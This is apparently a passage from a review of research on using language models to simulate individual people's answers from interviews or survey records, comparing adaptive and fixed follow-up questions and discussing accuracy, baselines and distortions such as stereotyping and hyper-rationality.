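The adaptive follow-ups raised accuracy by half a point, or one more correct answer for every eight people. The interval excludes a gain of more than 2.7 points (about two more correct answers for every three people), but a gain of one or two points remains possible. Given how much the difference varied from person to person, a study would need roughly 450 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, and about 110 for a gain of two.

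The interval for the full transcript is wider, and the transcript could add up to four points compared with no information, or one more correct answer per person. This conflicts less with the American study than it seems to, because interviews there added under five points on attitude questions, the type closest to these dilemmas.

These intervals account for the chance that other participants would have given different results, but they treat the 25 dilemmas as fixed. The effect of the follow-ups varied between dilemmas. With them, the model was right about eight more people on one dilemma and six fewer on another. If we instead treat the dilemmas as the sample and calculate an interval from the 25 differences, it runs from about −2 to +3 points, so a different set of similar dilemmas would probably not have shown a large benefit.

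One of the 20 people in the first cohort was an author of the study and the cohort's best-predicted participant. For this person, accuracy rose from 42.8% with the core answers to 62.8% with the full transcript. The average gain for everyone else was about 0.1 points, so the follow-ups' small average gain depends heavily on this one case. The same author asked a general-purpose assistant with months of stored memory about them to predict the 25 answers. It got 38.8% right, although it had also come across the study's materials.

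A language model had condensed, restated or written the core answers of three other participants. Excluding these three changed the gain from the follow-ups only slightly, to 0.4 points.

### Near misses on the rating scales

On the seven rating-scale questions, the interview might move the model's predictions closer to people's answers without making them exactly right, and exact matching would miss that improvement. The researchers therefore also counted predictions within one point of the answer as correct. By this measure, the no-information predictions were the most accurate, at 81.4%, followed by the summary at 74.2%, the core answers at 71.4% and the full transcript at 67.7%.

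The interview therefore seems to have made large errors more common. A model given no information about a person may predict answers near the middle of the scale, which are rarely far from anyone's actual answer. The interview may lead it to predict a stronger opinion, and the error is larger when that prediction is wrong. Exact accuracy on these questions was slightly higher with every interview input than with no information, so only the size of the errors got worse.

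The first version of the study, *Adaptive Interviewing for Persona Simulation in LLMs*, covered only the first cohort and reported that accuracy within one point rose from 57.9% with the core answers to 74.3% with the full transcript. The current revision gives 70.7% and 67.9% for the same 20 people, so the earlier figures no longer support a benefit from follow-ups.

### Adaptive and fixed follow-ups

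In the primary comparison, the model scored 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. Its accuracy was higher with the adaptive follow-ups for 12 people and with the fixed ones for 14.

Adaptive follow-ups improved on the core answers by 1.1 points and fixed follow-ups by 0.3 points, each with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With 26 people, chance could easily produce the 0.8-point difference between them. If the two gains are not negatively correlated across people, the margin of error for that difference is at most about 3.6 points, so adaptive questions could have a moderate advantage, or fixed questions a smaller one.

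The comparison has two other weaknesses. Participants answered the fixed follow-ups after the dilemmas, when they had just been thinking about conflicts between values. This may have led them to say more that was relevant, which would favour the fixed questions. The fixed follow-ups were also shorter and gave the model less to work with, which favours the adaptive ones. The similar scores could therefore result from these two biases cancelling out.

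On the 17 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 cited the fixed follow-ups in 59% of its explanations, compared with 38% for the adaptive follow-ups in the same cohort. Its predictions were no more accurate with the fixed follow-ups, so frequent citation is not a good sign that a question was useful.

### The two baselines change places

In the first cohort, the no-information baseline beat the majority answer by 6.9 points, while in the second the majority answer led by 6.1. The interview-based predictions stayed close to 40% in both, so whether the interview appears to help depends on the cohort and the baseline. In the first cohort, GPT-5 with core answers beat the majority answer by four points but did slightly worse than it did with no information. In the second, it did worse than the majority answer but better than it did with no information.

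A change of model does not explain this. Su and colleagues also ran the no-information prompt with GPT-5.1, which scored 42.8% in the first cohort and 37.0% in the second, almost the same as GPT-5. The question wording differed somewhat between the two cohorts, which may have affected both the participants and the model.

The difference between the cohorts could also be due to chance. Predictions from the core answers scored 2.7 points below predictions from no information in the first cohort (interval −7.1 to +1.5) and 2.6 points above them in the second (−2.0 to +7.2). The gap between these two results is 5.3 points, which is less than its margin of error of about 6.3.

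The researchers left out each participant's own answer when they calculated the majority answer, which may also have lowered this baseline's accuracy. If 20 people split evenly between two options, leaving out any one of them leaves nine who agree with that person and ten who do not, so the majority answer is wrong for all 20.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe the general problem in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Removing one observation moves the average of the others away from it, so a predictor that stays close to the average tends to score too low. When they trained standard models on random data, the models scored worse than guessing under leave-one-out cross-validation.

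The bias is strongest in small groups with close votes, so it could have lowered the majority score in the 20-person cohort. The majority score for all 46 people is higher than the average of the two cohorts' scores, perhaps because each majority then comes from a larger group. Correcting the bias would raise the majority baseline, which the interview-based predictions already fail to beat. It would not change the no-information score, so the bias can explain only part of the reversal.

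### Predictions that cite the follow-ups

Follow-ups might help on a few dilemmas and not on the rest, which would make their average effect small. The first version of the study made a similar argument. On the multiple-choice questions, predictions that cited follow-ups were right 45.5% of the time, compared with 39.3% for predictions that cited only core answers.

With both cohorts, these figures are 44.5% and 39.7%, a difference of 4.8 points (interval −3.4 to +13.1). But the majority answer, which uses no transcript, was also right more often in the cases where GPT-5 had cited a follow-up, by 7.3 points (0.1 to 15.1). Su and colleagues conclude that these cases were easier to predict.

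A better comparison uses the same cases with and without the follow-ups. In cases where GPT-5 cited a follow-up, it was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.9% for those same cases with only the core answers. Adding the follow-ups corrected 32 wrong predictions and made 21 right ones wrong. If the follow-ups had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

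### Replication with DeepSeek-V4 Pro

The researchers repeated the main comparison with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. It scored 35.0% with the core answers and 35.7% with the full transcript, a difference of 0.7 points (−1.4 to +2.7). With no information, it scored 37.2%. Its score with the full transcript was 5.0 points below the majority-answer baseline, and this time the interval (−8.2 to −1.7) excludes zero.

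Two models from different developers therefore gained almost nothing from the same follow-ups, so the result is less likely to be specific to GPT-5. However, this is not independent evidence about people, because both models used the same 46 transcripts.

The follow-ups may have helped DeepSeek on some questions and distracted it on others. Where the model cited a follow-up, its accuracy was 4.3 points higher with the longer transcript than with the core answers alone (0.7 to 7.9). Where it cited only core answers, its accuracy was 3.1 points lower with the longer transcript (−6.4 to +0.3). However, the model chose what to cite after reading the follow-ups, and its choice may partly reflect how easily it could justify a prediction. A fairer test would have someone other than the model choose the relevant follow-ups for each dilemma, and would supply only those.

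Each model was 40% accurate on these 25 choices, so if it made them on a person's behalf, it would usually choose differently than the person would. Su and colleagues caution against delegating value-laden choices to agents built this way.

### Recovering personality types

The follow-ups did help with one task, predicting people's MBTI types. GPT-5 named the two most likely types for each person, and the researchers counted a success if either matched a type the person had reported. The model succeeded for 15 of the 46 people when given the core answers and for 25 when given the full transcript. This increase of 21.7 percentage points (interval 4.3 to 39.1) was similar in both cohorts. In the second cohort, the success rate was 42% with the core answers, 46% with the fixed follow-ups added and 65% with the adaptive ones.

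The Big Five results hardly changed. The researchers split each trait score into low and high and measured the share of the five traits that the model classified correctly. The follow-ups raised this share by 1.3 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +7.8.

An improvement on only one of the tests is odd, because they measure overlapping traits. *Healthy Lifestyle Behavior, Goal Setting, and Personality among Older Adults* describes earlier research in which the MBTI's dimensions correlated with every Big Five trait except neuroticism. For example, the MBTI's thinking–feeling dimension correlated with agreeableness.

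The scoring may explain some of the discrepancy. A person just above the dividing line on a Big Five trait counts as high, just like someone with the maximum score, so a better estimate of the trait may not change the classification. The MBTI measure is more lenient because the model gets two guesses. In the first cohort, its best guess was right for only two of the 20 people, whichever input it used.

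The follow-ups may also have led people to describe themselves in ways that fit the type they believed they had. The MBTI result would then be real, but it would reflect people's self-image more than their behaviour. MBTI recovery was a secondary task with few participants, and a larger study should repeat it before anyone relies on it. Even if the result holds up, recovering someone's type is not evidence that a model can predict their decisions, because the same follow-ups barely changed predictions of people's answers to the dilemmas.

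### Ways the study could have missed an effect

The most important missing measurement is a retest. Su and colleagues presented each dilemma once, so nobody knows how often the participants would repeat their own answers. If they would repeat only slightly more than 40% of them, even an excellent interview could add little to prediction accuracy.

The results on the study's mirrored questions are somewhat concerning. Five pairs of questions presented the same choice in different forms, for instance by moving the equal split of money to a different place in the list of options or by reversing a statement to be rated. Participants took the same position on both questions in only 32.6% of pairs. The model's predictions were consistent more often, in 48% of pairs with the full transcript and 60% with no information. The model predicted both of a person's positions correctly in 18.7% of pairs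 with the full transcript and 18.3% with no information.

This inconsistency does not show that participants answered at random. A difference in wording or circumstances can matter to someone even when the researchers regard two questions as equivalent. That person might give the same two answers a week later, and a sufficiently detailed interview might predict both. Researchers can distinguish unstable answers from answers that depend on such details only by asking the identical questions again.

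Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six scenarios. They asked again six to eight days later, changing the characters' names to make participants less likely to remember the first survey. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, but only 14% moved to the opposite side of the midpoint.

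Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When a choice divided the participants, people gave their own less frequent answer 10–18% of the time. That implies that two of a person's answers to the same choice would agree roughly 80% of the time. People were almost perfectly consistent on choices where nearly everyone agreed.

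Neither study used the 25 dilemmas, and people may change their minds more often when they have more than two options. Still, these results suggest that the participants would have repeated well over 40% of their answers, which leaves a good deal to predict from an interview.

Unstable answers would also shrink any benefit from the follow-ups, but not necessarily hide it. Suppose people give their settled answer 70% of the time, and the follow-ups reveal that answer for an additional 10% of dilemmas. Accuracy would rise by about 4 to 6 points, depending on the number of options, and the interval for the follow-ups excludes a gain that large. If they revealed it for only an additional 4% of dilemmas, accuracy would rise by around two points, which the study could easily have missed.

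The young and fairly uniform sample is a weaker explanation. The majority answer was right only about 40% of the time, so participants disagreed often enough to leave plenty of individual variation to predict. The sample's age matters more for whether the result generalises. An older person might describe decades of actual decisions, and these could be more informative about their values than a 22-year-old's expectations.

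The task order would, if anything, have favoured the interviews. Participants spent an hour reflecting on their values before they reached the dilemmas, which could have brought their choices closer to what they had just said. The late timing and shorter length of the fixed follow-ups affect only the comparison with adaptive ones and can't explain why the full transcript did no better than the core answers.

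A more plausible reason the study could have missed an effect is that three to five follow-ups were too few, or covered the wrong topics. The interviewer was trying to understand the person in general, without knowing which dilemmas would come later. After examining the transcripts, the researchers attributed most of the errors to missing information. Follow-ups about how someone had handled similar conflicts might work better, and the results for these more general questions don't rule that out.

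## Adaptive and fixed interviews compared by random assignment

When researchers delete the follow-ups from a transcript, as Su and colleagues did, the remaining answers still come from someone who was talking to an adaptive interviewer. People may keep their first answers short if they expect more questions, and say more if they know they have only one chance. Researchers therefore have to conduct a fixed interview to learn how well it predicts answers, and random assignment makes the people who receive it comparable to those who receive an adaptive one. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 293 consumers to one of the two kinds of interview. The adaptive interviewer drew out 56% more words, but the predictions were no more accurate.

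### An interview about windows and doors

The participants were homeowners from an online panel who had replaced windows or doors in the past year or planned to do so in the next. They answered aloud. The open questions covered their feelings about replacing windows, how they made the decision, which brands they knew, and what they thought of one anonymous brand that took part in the study.

In the fixed group (154 people), participants recorded one answer to each question, with no follow-ups. The questions were quite detailed. One asked people to describe their purchase from start to finish and listed the points to cover, such as what triggered the need, what research they did and who was involved. In the AI group (139 people), a language model had a written objective with nearly the same points and asked adaptive follow-ups until it judged the objective met. Another 24 people spoke to professional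 human interviewers.

The fixed group therefore gave only core answers, while the AI group produced full transcripts. No group received fixed follow-ups, so the AI and fixed groups differed both in how many questions people were asked and in whether those questions were adapted to the person.

All participants then evaluated the same marketing material from the brand. They rated two mailers and two 30-second commercials from 1 to 5 on five statements, such as "This mailer grabs my attention". They also ranked three claims about the company's windows by appeal and three claims about vinyl windows by how worrying they were. Participants explained their reactions in their own words. The interviews had not discussed any of this material, so there was little risk of leakage.

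### More words, themes and customer needs

| | Fixed questions | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of participant speech | 4.3 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Participant's words | 609 | 952 | 1,404 |
| Themes covered about the purchase (of 9) | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Customer needs per interview | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Different needs found in 24 interviews | 76 | 112 | 109 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |

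The AI interviews covered more themes than the fixed ones in three of the four blocks of questions. The exception was the short opening block, where the AI interviewer had only three turns. Among people who said the same amount about their purchase, those in the AI group still covered about one more theme, so length does not fully explain the difference.

The theme counts are somewhat biased towards the AI interviewer, because the researchers derived the themes from the objectives they had given it. The largest gap, on brand awareness (3.3 of 4 themes against 1.7), may also be partly due to question format. The fixed interview asked by multiple choice whether people had heard of the brand, so they had less reason to mention it aloud.

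The needs are benefits that customers want, such as confidence that new windows will lower their energy bills. GPT-4o extracted them from the transcripts, and an automatic procedure merged similar ones into a list of 252. The list still contains near-duplicates, including several versions of wanting affordable windows, so the totals are probably too high. But the difference between 112 and 76 needs from the same number of interviews is large, and a company looking for ideas has good reason to prefer the AI interviewer. On a budget of about $5,000 per method, the AI interviews yielded 238 needs, the fixed interviews 188 and the human interviews 109.

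### Equally accurate predictions

The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that can process images and video, to predict each person's reactions to the marketing material. They compared a demographic input with a full input. The demographic input was fairly detailed, covering income, education, household, home value, and recent or planned home projects. The full input added the interview and 34 questionnaire items about traits such as price consciousness and minimalism. As preregistered, they left the small group interviewed by humans out of this comparison.

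In the table, each pair of scores shows the demographic input followed by the full input.

| Score | Fixed questions | AI interviewer | p for the difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating accuracy (closeness) | 0.726, 0.742 | 0.731, 0.743 | 0.69 |
| Ranking agreement | 0.260, 0.344 | 0.314, 0.345 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of explanations | 0.734, 0.758 | 0.723, 0.744 | 0.12 |
| Rank correlation of ratings across people | 0.02, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.20 | 0.86 |

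With the full input, the predicted ratings were off by an average of 1.03 points on the five-point scale in both groups. Predictions from demographics were only about 0.05 points worse. Ranking agreement is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of claims in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 0.345 means the model ordered 67% of the pairs correctly, versus 50% for random guessing.

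In the fixed group, the full input was significantly better than demographics on all four scores. In the AI group, the gains in rating accuracy (p = 0.09) and ranking agreement (p = 0.21) were not significant. This does not show that fixed interviews are better, because two gains can be nearly equal even if only one is significant. The researchers therefore tested for an interaction, that is, whether the gain depends on the type of interview. They subtracted each person's demographic score from their full-input score and compared the average difference between the two groups. For the rank correlation, which has no value for a single person, they compared the groups' gains by resampling participants. None of the interactions was significant.

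The rank correlation is the clearest sign that the full input gave the model useful information about individuals. The model could barely predict who would give higher ratings from demographics alone, but did so modestly well from the full input. The correlation covers 12 of the 20 rating questions because it was undefined for the others in at least one group or resample.

Some of this gain may have come from the 34 questionnaire items, which were also included in the full input. Both groups answered the same items, so the items do not favour either interview, but they could have made some of the follow-ups redundant. For example, someone who has already rated their own price consciousness may not reveal much more by talking about quotes from installers.

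The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, leaving out the commercials because the model can't process video. With the full input, rating accuracy was 0.682 in the fixed group and 0.697 in the AI group, and ranking agreement was 0.316 and 0.381. Neither these differences nor the interactions were significant. Ranking agreement had improved more in the fixed group with Gemini, but it improved slightly more in the AI group with GPT-5 mini, so the apparent advantage of fixed interviews on this measure was probably noise. Both models are small, and a stronger one might make better use of the longer transcripts, although newer models did not increase the value of interviews in the study by Park and colleagues.

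### The strength of the evidence

Random assignment allowed Deng and colleagues to measure the whole effect of an adaptive interview, which can change the participants as well as the transcript. The extra questions may tire participants, or make them think harder about windows and then judge the commercials differently. A researcher who uses adaptive interviews gets any such effects too, but comparing only the transcripts misses them.

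The explanations provide weak evidence of such an effect. When the model received only demographics, its explanations were closer to people's own in the fixed group than in the AI group (0.734 against 0.723, p = 0.003). The prompt did not contain the interview, so the difference must come from the participants or from what they said about the marketing material. The adaptive interview may have changed how people explained their reactions. The groups may also have differed by chance, or the researchers' exclusions after assignment may have affected one group more than the other.

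Comparing different people makes the estimate less precise. Subtracting each person's demographic score removes some of the noise, but not enough to show whether adaptive questioning increases the gain. On rating accuracy, the gain was 0.004 smaller in the AI group than in the fixed group, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about −0.022 to +0.015. The gain in the fixed group was only 0.016, so adaptive questioning could have nearly doubled it or eliminated it. A study would need about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an additional gain of 0.015.

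The rank correlation gives somewhat stronger evidence against a large benefit. It rose by 0.18 in the fixed group and 0.17 in the AI group, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.13 to +0.11, which excludes a doubling of the fixed group's gain. Rating accuracy could also improve with better information, since it rose from 0.743 to 0.787 when the researchers added the person's reactions to the other mailer or commercial.

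Deng and colleagues conclude that the gains from interviews come from the topics people are asked about, "not from how adaptively they are asked". Their results make a large benefit from adaptive questions unlikely, but they don't show that the topics matter, because both groups discussed the same ones. The study covers only one expensive purchase, which people tend to research carefully. Follow-up questions might be more useful for products that people buy out of habit.

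Participants evaluated the marketing material only once, so it is also unclear how consistent their answers were and thus how accurately a model could predict them. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026), 51 American office workers rated four proposed AI tools for working with documents, then rated them again three days later. They gave exactly the same rating 44.6% of the time. GPT-4o predicted 30.0% of ratings correctly from interviews, 25.9% from basic job and demographic details, and 25.6% with no information, but these differences were not significant. The accuracy with interviews was 23% of the way from the no-information baseline to the retest rate.

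These interviews averaged 43 minutes of speech about people's work and their use of AI, but no interviewer was present to ask follow-up questions, so they can't show whether adaptive questions help. They do show that reactions to new products other than windows are also hard to predict. Wang and Siu also found that the simulated respondents were too agreeable. About 30% of participants said they had no interest in a tool that turns documents into audio, but only one simulated respondent was comparably dismissive. The model received only the interview passages that a search program selected for each question, so the model may not have seen some useful ones.

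### Richer and more predictive interviews

A richer interview does not necessarily make predictions more accurate. A company looking for customer needs benefits from any new need, even if only one participant mentions it, but a prediction improves only if the interview reveals something that affects that person's answer and that the model could not already infer. Follow-ups may establish who helped choose the windows and what research they did, but these details are of little help in predicting whether a mailer in a handwritten style will catch someone's attention. Deng and colleagues also found that the model often reasoned differently from the participant, so even relevant details did not always help.

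Most other studies of AI interviewers measure how rich the answers are. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, asked Americans what makes their lives meaningful, and randomly assigned some of them to write in open text fields instead of talking to an AI interviewer. People wrote 142% more words in the interviews than in the text fields, and trained sociologists thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of their views. Geiecke and Jaravel did not test whether held-out answers could be predicted better from the interviews.

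*Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (Chopra and Haaland, 2025) comes closer to such a test. In the study, an AI interviewed people about why they do or don't invest in the stock market. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, the content of these interviews predicted choices participants made in another survey eight months later. Adaptive interviews can therefore contain information about people's later choices, but a fixed interview might have predicted them equally well.

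Adapting the questions may not be what makes interviews richer. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023) compared two chatbots based on language models with one that asked prewritten questions, in a study with 399 users. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, people were more satisfied with the language-model interviewer, but their answers were no richer than with follow-ups that were the same for everyone. Current language models may ask better questions than the older ones used in that study. Still, some of the additional material in the window study may have come from asking people more questions.

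### Choosing questions to predict particular answers

The AI interviewer in the window study had no information about which reactions the model would later predict. Adaptive questions might help more if the interviewer chose them to improve those predictions. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, using real people's existing answers to closed survey questions about values.

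The adaptive method starts with 2,058 profiles of real people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. GPT-5 mini estimated how likely each profile was to choose each answer to each question. The method assumes that a new person resembles one of these profiles and gives each profile a probability of being the match. After each answer, it multiplies each profile's probability by the probability that the profile would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. The next question is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the target answers. In the fixed interview, everyone answers one list of questions, selected in advance using the same model of people.

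The researchers tested both approaches on 17,692 people and five target questions, each with four possible answers. They scored the predictions by log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer. Lower scores are better, and giving each of the four answers a probability of 25% scores 1.386.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 86 (all) |
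|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Fixed list | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

Adaptive questions gave better predictions after 5 and 10 questions, but the fixed list was better from 15 to 50. The paper's text describes the adaptive method as best up to 15 questions, which does not match these figures. The differences are small. After 5 questions, the typical probability given to the correct answer was 36.1% with adaptive questions and 35.4% with the fixed list. After 20, the probabilities were 36.8% and 37.6%.

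Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in how the model represents people. If the early answers point to the wrong profiles, the adaptive method keeps choosing questions that distinguish between those profiles and gathers little information about the alternatives. A fixed list covers a wider range of questions. In a simulation where people did behave like the profiles, adaptive questions remained ahead until every question had been asked. An AI interviewer could make a similar mistake by pursuing a misleading first impression, although open conversation gives people more opportunity to correct it.

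The fixed list did well partly because the researchers had selected it for the five target questions. After 20 questions, a random list scored 1.036, worse than adaptive questions. This suggests that a researcher who knows what to predict, and has time for more than about ten questions, may gain more from choosing a good fixed list than from adapting the questions to each person. Because there were only five target questions, the point at which the fixed list overtakes adaptive questions could easily differ in another survey.

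*Whom to Query for What* (2026) reports larger gains from a method that chooses both which questions to ask and who answers them. On one survey, with 10% of people answering in each round, its accuracy was 17.1% higher than the best alternative's after one question and 12.6% higher after four. But the method also uses respondents' answers to predict those of people it didn't ask, so the gains can't be attributed to adaptive questions alone.

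## Simulated respondents built from survey records

A researcher can give the model a person's answers to closed survey questions instead of an interview transcript. Closed questions are quicker to answer than an interviewer's, and many organisations have been collecting answers to them for years. In Park and colleagues' study, the model predicted survey answers about as well from these records as from two-hour interviews, but the records and the test questions came from the same questionnaire. Two other studies used survey records to predict answers to a different kind of question. Both drew on the same panel of about 2,000 Americans, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the predictions differently.

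### The panel and its first test

The researchers behind *Twin-2K-500* surveyed a sample of Americans, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, four times in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first survey, 2,058 completed all four. This took them almost two and a half hours in total and earned them $37 each. The first three waves contained 500 questions:

- 14 about demographics
- 279 from personality tests
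- 85 testing cognitive abilities such as numeracy and logic
- 34 about economic preferences, including the dictator and trust games
- 48 from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement
- 40 asking whether the person would buy a product at a given price

The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions about biases and prices two to four weeks after people first answered them. The researchers held out the first answers to these questions and gave the model the other 412 answers.

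OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7% on closeness (the same as exact matching for yes-or-no questions). People's own retest answers scored 81.7%, so the model's normalised accuracy was 87.7%. Random answers scored 59.2%. A dozen variations in the model, prompt and record format scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) later gained only about 1.2 points by reorganising the records.

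According to the paper, the data show promise for simulations that "predict human behavior well". But it reports neither a no-information baseline nor a demographic one, so its results can't show how much the 412 answers contributed.

### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng and colleagues invited the panel back between April and June 2025, and 1,784 people took part in at least one of 19 new studies. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, interest in a particular job and the perceived fairness of surcharges. Some studies repeated well-known experiments, but others used new material whose results the model could not have learned in training. GPT-4.1 received each person's full survey record.

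| Input | Closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| No information | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Demographics (14 questions) | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Survey record (500 questions) | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Predictions from the full record were 1.4 points more accurate than those made with no information about the person. They were only 0.2 points more accurate than predictions from the 14 demographic answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The full record was clearly better for ranking people, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. That figure slightly overstates what the model inferred about individuals, because even the no-information predictions had a correlation of 0.080. This correlation arose because participants saw different versions of some questions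 and the model's answers varied with the version.

The simulated respondents did not predict group averages well either. On a typical outcome, the predicted average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give a similar error.

The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers, but none of these improved the results. The original GPT-4.1 did best with its randomness set to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and closeness to 75.2%. Current models may be more accurate, although the newer model in Park and colleagues' rerun gained no more from personal data than the older one did.

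### Why the two papers read so differently

The two studies disagree even though four of the dataset paper's six authors also worked on the later study. The simulated respondents were only slightly less accurate in the second test, scoring 11.9 points above random answers, compared with 12.6 in the first.

In the dataset paper, the simulated respondents reach 87.7% of people's retest accuracy, and random answers reach 72%. Peng and colleagues added a baseline in which the model has no information about the person. This baseline accounts for 10.5 of the 11.9 points by which their simulated respondents beat random answers. If people repeated their answers to the new questions as consistently as they repeated the old ones, the simulated respondents in this later, more pessimistic paper would reach 92% of retest accuracy, which is higher than in the dataset paper, and the baseline would reach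 90%.

Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations across people, while the dataset paper measured how close predictions were to actual answers, which can be high even if everyone gets the same prediction.

The two papers also used different questions, so the choice of score might not fully explain why their results differ. Zhang and Ma (2026) avoid this problem in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, because they repeated the original test with the same people and held-out answers and calculated both accuracy and correlation. Their six models had accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, much like the original result. But the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers could produce. The original test therefore looks about as discouraging as the later studies when researchers score it the same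 way. This fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that predicting the item mean for everyone beats the simulated respondents on that test.

### How much the records could predict

A weak correlation may be due to limited information in the survey records rather than to the language model. To estimate how much useful information the records contain, Peng and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, trained decision trees on some participants' answers to each new question and tested them on the rest. Even after training on 650 people's answers, the trees' average correlation stayed below 0.29.

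Either the records contain little information relevant to these questions, or people's answers are too unstable for any method to predict well. Peng and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that researchers may need new scales, but to rule out the second they would need to ask the same people the new questions again.

The language model was given no one's answers to the new questions, but it ranked people about as well as decision trees trained on 180 people's answers. Its predictions were only as close to the actual answers as those of trees trained on about 75 people. The simulated respondents therefore seem more useful than the raw correlation suggests, at least to a researcher who wants to know roughly who will score higher and can't run even a small study.

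### Better and worse predictions

Peng and colleagues found that correlations varied widely between questions. Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills and people's dealings with technology, and for questions answered on a rating scale. They were also relatively high for questions about personality, conflict and helping others. They were lower for political questions, questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and questions that participants saw in different versions.

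The correlation for a question about feeling a lack of control rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, one of the best results. The record includes scales for anxiety, depression and neuroticism, which probably helped. At the other extreme, simulated and human ratings of an idea's creativity were not significantly correlated, and the personality tests and economic games reveal little about a person's taste in ideas.

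Simulated respondents could predict averages well without predicting individuals well. When asked which advertising practices violate privacy, they ranked the practices in much the same order as people did. But they could hardly predict which people would feel more violated than others; the correlation was close to zero.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for systematic errors in the simulated answers and identified five.

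They call the first insufficient individuation, meaning that the simulated respondents are too much alike. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a fault when simulating a population, but less clearly one when predicting individuals. If predictions and answers have a correlation of r, squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions would have a fifth of the standard deviation of people's answers.

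Stereotyping means relying too heavily on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the full record differed by an average of 0.132 from predictions based on demographics and 0.252 from people's actual answers. Part of the larger gap arises because people's answers are noisier than a model's predictions. Results on particular questions are stronger evidence of stereotyping. For example, conservatives were less supportive than liberals of government rules on fees and surcharges, but the simulated respondents exaggerated this difference by overstating liberals' support.

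The simulated respondents were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this difference between groups representation bias, and suspect that the model's training data represent these groups better. But moderates may be easier to predict by any method if their answers are closer to the middle of the scale, and Park and colleagues found that groups can differ in how consistently they answer.

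The fourth distortion is ideological bias. The simulated respondents were less averse to hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and more willing to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare. In the earlier test, about 45% of the panel supported increasing deportations, but 74% of the simulated respondents opposed it.

The last distortion, hyper-rationality, is that simulated respondents give more accurate and more rational answers than people do. In one experiment from the original test, respondents had to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls people's estimates towards it. Almost 99% of the simulated respondents gave the right answer, 54. In another experiment, 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk of death, compared with only 4% of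 simulated respondents.

Simulated respondents can also be more irrational than real people when a question comes from a famous experiment. People often stick with the default option, and a classic study found this for organ donation. Peng and colleagues tested defaults for both organ donation and green energy plans. Their human participants showed the effect only for green energy, while the simulated respondents showed it only for organ donation. This suggests that the model's answers reflected published results more than the information about people in its prompt.

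Hyper-rationality may depend heavily on the model. Zhang and Ma tested whether simulated respondents reproduced the panel's results in the 16 bias experiments. Five of their six models reproduced between 5 and 7 of the results, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. The correlations between its answers and those of individual panel members were still generally small, so a model can reproduce human biases on average without predicting who will show them.

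### Whether the answers measure the same traits

Researchers may also want to use simulated respondents to study how personality traits relate to each other or to behaviour. For that, the simulated answers have to measure personality in the same way that human answers do. Zhang and Ma call this psychometric comparability and tested it by having models fill in two Big Five questionnaires using different parts of people's records.

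The relevance of the input mattered more than its size. Answers to questions related to the Big Five predicted questionnaire responses nearly as well as the full records did, while demographics did much worse. With the more relevant inputs, the simulated trait scores were also related to other scales roughly as human scores are.

But the individual questions did not work the same way for people and simulated respondents. A trait score combines the answers to several items, and it's only safe to compare scores between two groups if each item reflects the trait equally strongly in both, a property called metric invariance. On the first questionnaire, no model achieved this with any input. More than half of the items differed between people and simulated respondents, and many were more strongly tied to their trait in the simulated answers. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the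 items differed.

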